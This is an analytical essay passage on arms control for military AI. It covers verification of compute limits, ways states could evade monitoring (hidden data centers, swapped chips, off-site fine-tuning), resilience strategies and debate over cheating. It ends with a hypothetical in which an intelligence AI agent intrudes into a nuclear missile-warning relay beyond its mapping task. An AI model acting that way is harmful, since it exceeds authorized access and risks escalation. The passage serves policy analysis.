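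Detection may also come too late to help. If software launched a missile, the other side would find out only once the missile was in the air. Cyber intrusions can stay hidden for much longer. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside important American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Finding an intrusion doesn't reveal its purpose, because code that lets a state spy on a warning system may also let it switch the system off.

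A ban on such attacks must also make clear which networks it protects. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks connect to the nuclear ones. A full list would give a rival targets, but without one, a state could attack a protected network by accident, or do so deliberately and claim it was an accident.

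### Limits on capability

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and Kahl adds that a military drone or satellite with AI on board looks much like one without it. Limits on capability therefore have to rely on something inspectors can see or measure.

#### Visible hardware

States can limit the size, range, payload or number of their weapons, whatever software the weapons use. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, including some that could have carried conventional explosives, because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Satellites and ordinary intelligence could do much of the checking for limits on AI weapons, at least larger ones, so states would reveal fewer secrets.

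But checking a limit on the number of drones would not reveal whether a software update had enabled them to attack as a coordinated swarm. The limit would also not cover hacking tools and planning software, which have no distinctive hardware, or civilian drones, which soldiers can quickly fit with explosives.

#### Inspecting military systems

Inspectors could instead test the software in a weapon, but its owner could update it after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre describe two ways to deal with this. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors to any change, or engineers could build the permitted software into a chip so that nobody could rewrite it. But if Aldmark made a routine update on the eve of a conflict, Brenn might take the alert as a sign that Aldmark was breaking the agreement.

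*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with secure devices that enforce agreed rules. A device in a drone might confirm that the drone's software includes certain limits on behavior. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that such a device could enforce a promise about the drone's future behavior, which an ordinary inspection can't do. Both ideas are speculative. The owner might swap the chip for an unrestricted one when a war began, and rivals would have to trust whoever made the device.

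#### Monitoring large computing facilities

Uranium enrichment leaves physical traces that inspectors can measure, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data center could not tell from physical evidence whether a computation was permitted. They would need to check what the chips had been doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that states declare and looking for computing that they don't. Suppose Aldmark declares that 10,000 chips spent two months training a translation model. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If it doesn't, Aldmark might have trained something else as well.

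Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence services

States could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary visits to data centers are possible now, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspections thorough enough to expose active deception are not yet feasible.

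Undeclared facilities are the weakest point in a system for monitoring AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that if a dangerous model needed fewer chips, states could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, but that finding hidden chips would become impractical much sooner. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

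The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to find facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments could probably find many more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but this does not show where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves because hidden data centers are hard to detect.

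Limits on computing become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If a military model needed 10,000 chips today and its requirements fell at the same rate, 625 would be enough in three years. Those chips would use less than one megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. Requirements for other kinds of model may fall faster or slower, but a fixed limit would still allow more capable models every year.

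Many military models already use too little computing power to fall under any likely limit. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. The drones at Zaporizhzhia each needed only one cheap computer.

Monitoring a training run would not show what happens to the model afterwards either. Aldmark could train a civilian model under full inspection, then copy it to an army base and adapt it there with far fewer chips than the training needed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes devices that would let a model run only on approved chips in known civilian data centers. These might stop an army from secretly using the largest civilian models, provided its government could not steal the models or rebuild them without the restriction. The devices would not affect models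 that anyone can already download.

Despite these gaps, the monitoring could make it harder to build the most powerful models in secret, as long as building them requires huge data centers. But it would be a poor way to enforce a ban on drones that pick their own targets.

### Making it less profitable to move first

A state can also reduce what its rival would gain by getting ahead. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this the AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's new military AI quickly. They aim to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. For example, submarines that could survive a surprise attack and strike back made such an attack less attractive.

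In a related but more detailed proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr would have the United States disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, protect them against attack and build spares. It would also improve cybersecurity and disaster recovery more widely, and prepare essential services to keep working at reduced capacity. He still wants heavy investment in AI, so that the country doesn't fall far behind and panic. Washington and Beijing could also promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he doesn't expect them to trust such a promise much at first.

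RAND's race game shows why preparing for a rival's win might help. In the earlier example, the temptation to race, g, was 16 and the shared harm was 10, so both states raced. Suppose Aldmark's preparations would leave it 20 better off if Brenn won, and would reduce Brenn's prize for winning by 20. Then g falls to 12 for both states, because Aldmark has less to lose and Brenn has less to win. If Brenn prepares in the same way, g falls to 8, which is below the shared harm, so mutual restraint becomes possible. Neither state had to inspect the other, though each would still need to be more than 80 percent sure of the other's restraint.

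These numbers are only illustrative. Resilience also makes arms control harder. If a state hides and scatters its data centers, a rival will have more trouble checking a limit on computing. The rival may also see some countermeasures, such as a new tool for disabling Brenn's drones, as preparations for an attack, though patches to hospital software are unlikely to cause alarm.

Some of this spending would be worthwhile even without a rival. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, doubts that agreements with rivals can improve American security, but that argument is no reason to forgo better cybersecurity. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as an advantage in its own right. A country's gains from AI depend partly on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country with the best models might still end up behind.

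Drexler makes a broader case for cooperation, based on rivals' uncertainty. They can't be sure what next year's AI will do, what the other side has built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform against an enemy that adapts, so no government can be confident of winning. If one did become confident, its rival might also expect it to win and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones, to prevent that.

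Drexler recommends that rivals start with joint work on safety standards, defensive uses of AI and ways to verify agreements. None of this would require them to stop competing, and they could shift toward cooperation later. He expects advanced AI to make software much more secure and let states prove facts about their weapons without revealing how the weapons work. AI could then help states build defenses in large numbers.

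Uncertainty can also encourage racing, which weakens Drexler's argument. A government that can't rule out a decisive Chinese or American lead may spend more on AI as insurance. The argument is strongest for measures that a state would not regret if its rival never cooperated, and less persuasive as a reason to stop developing a capability that might turn out to matter.

### The case that China would cheat

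Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement so that it can break it. American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They add that China is behind in important areas, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. Inspectors also couldn't tell a model used to write legal briefs from one used to write phishing campaigns, because the same model can do both. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny advanced chips and software to its rivals instead.

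Trachtenberg's objection would apply even if inspections were perfect. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the current international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and so will not accept limits that hold them back. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least.

There is evidence for both arguments. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program after promising to give up such weapons, and a country with a free press and independent courts would have found that program much harder to hide. The same difference would affect AI, because whistleblowers are among the few sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues consider ready to use, and an American engineer could probably speak up more safely than a Chinese one.

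But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that China intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on China's conduct under trade agreements and on violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. That conduct is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what China would do under an agreement that also protected it. Their alternative depends on keeping chips from China, yet they describe how smugglers and cloud services have helped Chinese buyers get around American controls. If governments can't track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce those controls.

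The best reply to the sceptics is to choose measures that a cheater would gain little by breaking. If China ignored a call on the incident channel, the United States would know within hours and would be no weaker than if the channel had never existed. If a Chinese robot ship broke a rule about keeping its distance, American sailors would see it. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this reply because, in the model, a deal needs less monitoring when there is less to gain from cheating. Trachtenberg himself accepts talks and open communications, though he expects little from them and opposes turning them into negotiations.

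The naval rules of 1972 suggest that an agreement can be valuable even when neither side is tempted to break it. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and neither could do it alone. But the rules did not slow the naval competition, and an AI hotline would not slow the race for better AI. The case for scepticism remains strong for limits on capability, where secret cheating could bring a large gain.

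### When a cyber operation reaches a nuclear warning system

Suppose Aldmark's intelligence service tells an AI agent to map the computers that Brenn's army uses for supplies. The agent finds a link to a relay station that carries data from Brenn's missile-warning satellites. It mistakes the station for another supply computer and tries to install a tool there, and the station goes down.

Brenn's officers see the satellite data stop and find signs of an intruder. The cause could be an accident, ordinary spying or an attempt to blind Brenn before a missile attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between continents, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner.

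Resilience is the first safeguard. If Brenn's satellites go down but its separate radars show no missiles, and its submarines would survive an attack, its leaders can wait. If the satellites were its only warning system and its missiles were easy to destroy, even a brief outage could lead its leaders to consider launching.

The incident channel helps next if someone answers it. Aldmark may not know what has happened, so Brenn might have to call first. Aldmark's duty officer could say that the government had not ordered an attack and was shutting down its agents while it investigated. This would be more useful than a denial alone because Brenn could check whether the intrusion stopped.

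Suppose Brenn thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the outage is the start of an attack. A denial alone would not change this estimate if an attacker were as likely to issue one as an innocent state. But suppose an innocent Aldmark would stop the intrusion in time in 80 percent of cases, and an attacking Aldmark would do so in only 10 percent. Brenn's estimate should then fall to about 1.4 percent if the intrusion stops in time and rise to about 33 percent if it doesn't.

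Mistakes about who was responsible could then make the channel dangerous. If a third state, Corvey, had broken in through Aldmark's servers, shutting down Aldmark's own agents would not stop the intrusion, and Brenn might conclude that Aldmark was lying. Aldmark would do better to admit that it didn't know who was responsible and offer to help cut off the servers.

A rule against letting AI enter nuclear command networks might have prevented the incident, but only if Aldmark had known that the relay station was part of one. Brenn may have kept that secret to protect the station. A limit on large training runs would probably not have helped, because the agent could have been a copy of an existing model. A rule requiring agents to stop and ask a person before changing anything on an unfamiliar military network might have worked better. Aldmark could have adopted it without Brenn's agreement,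 and had good reason to, since it never meant to touch the warning system.
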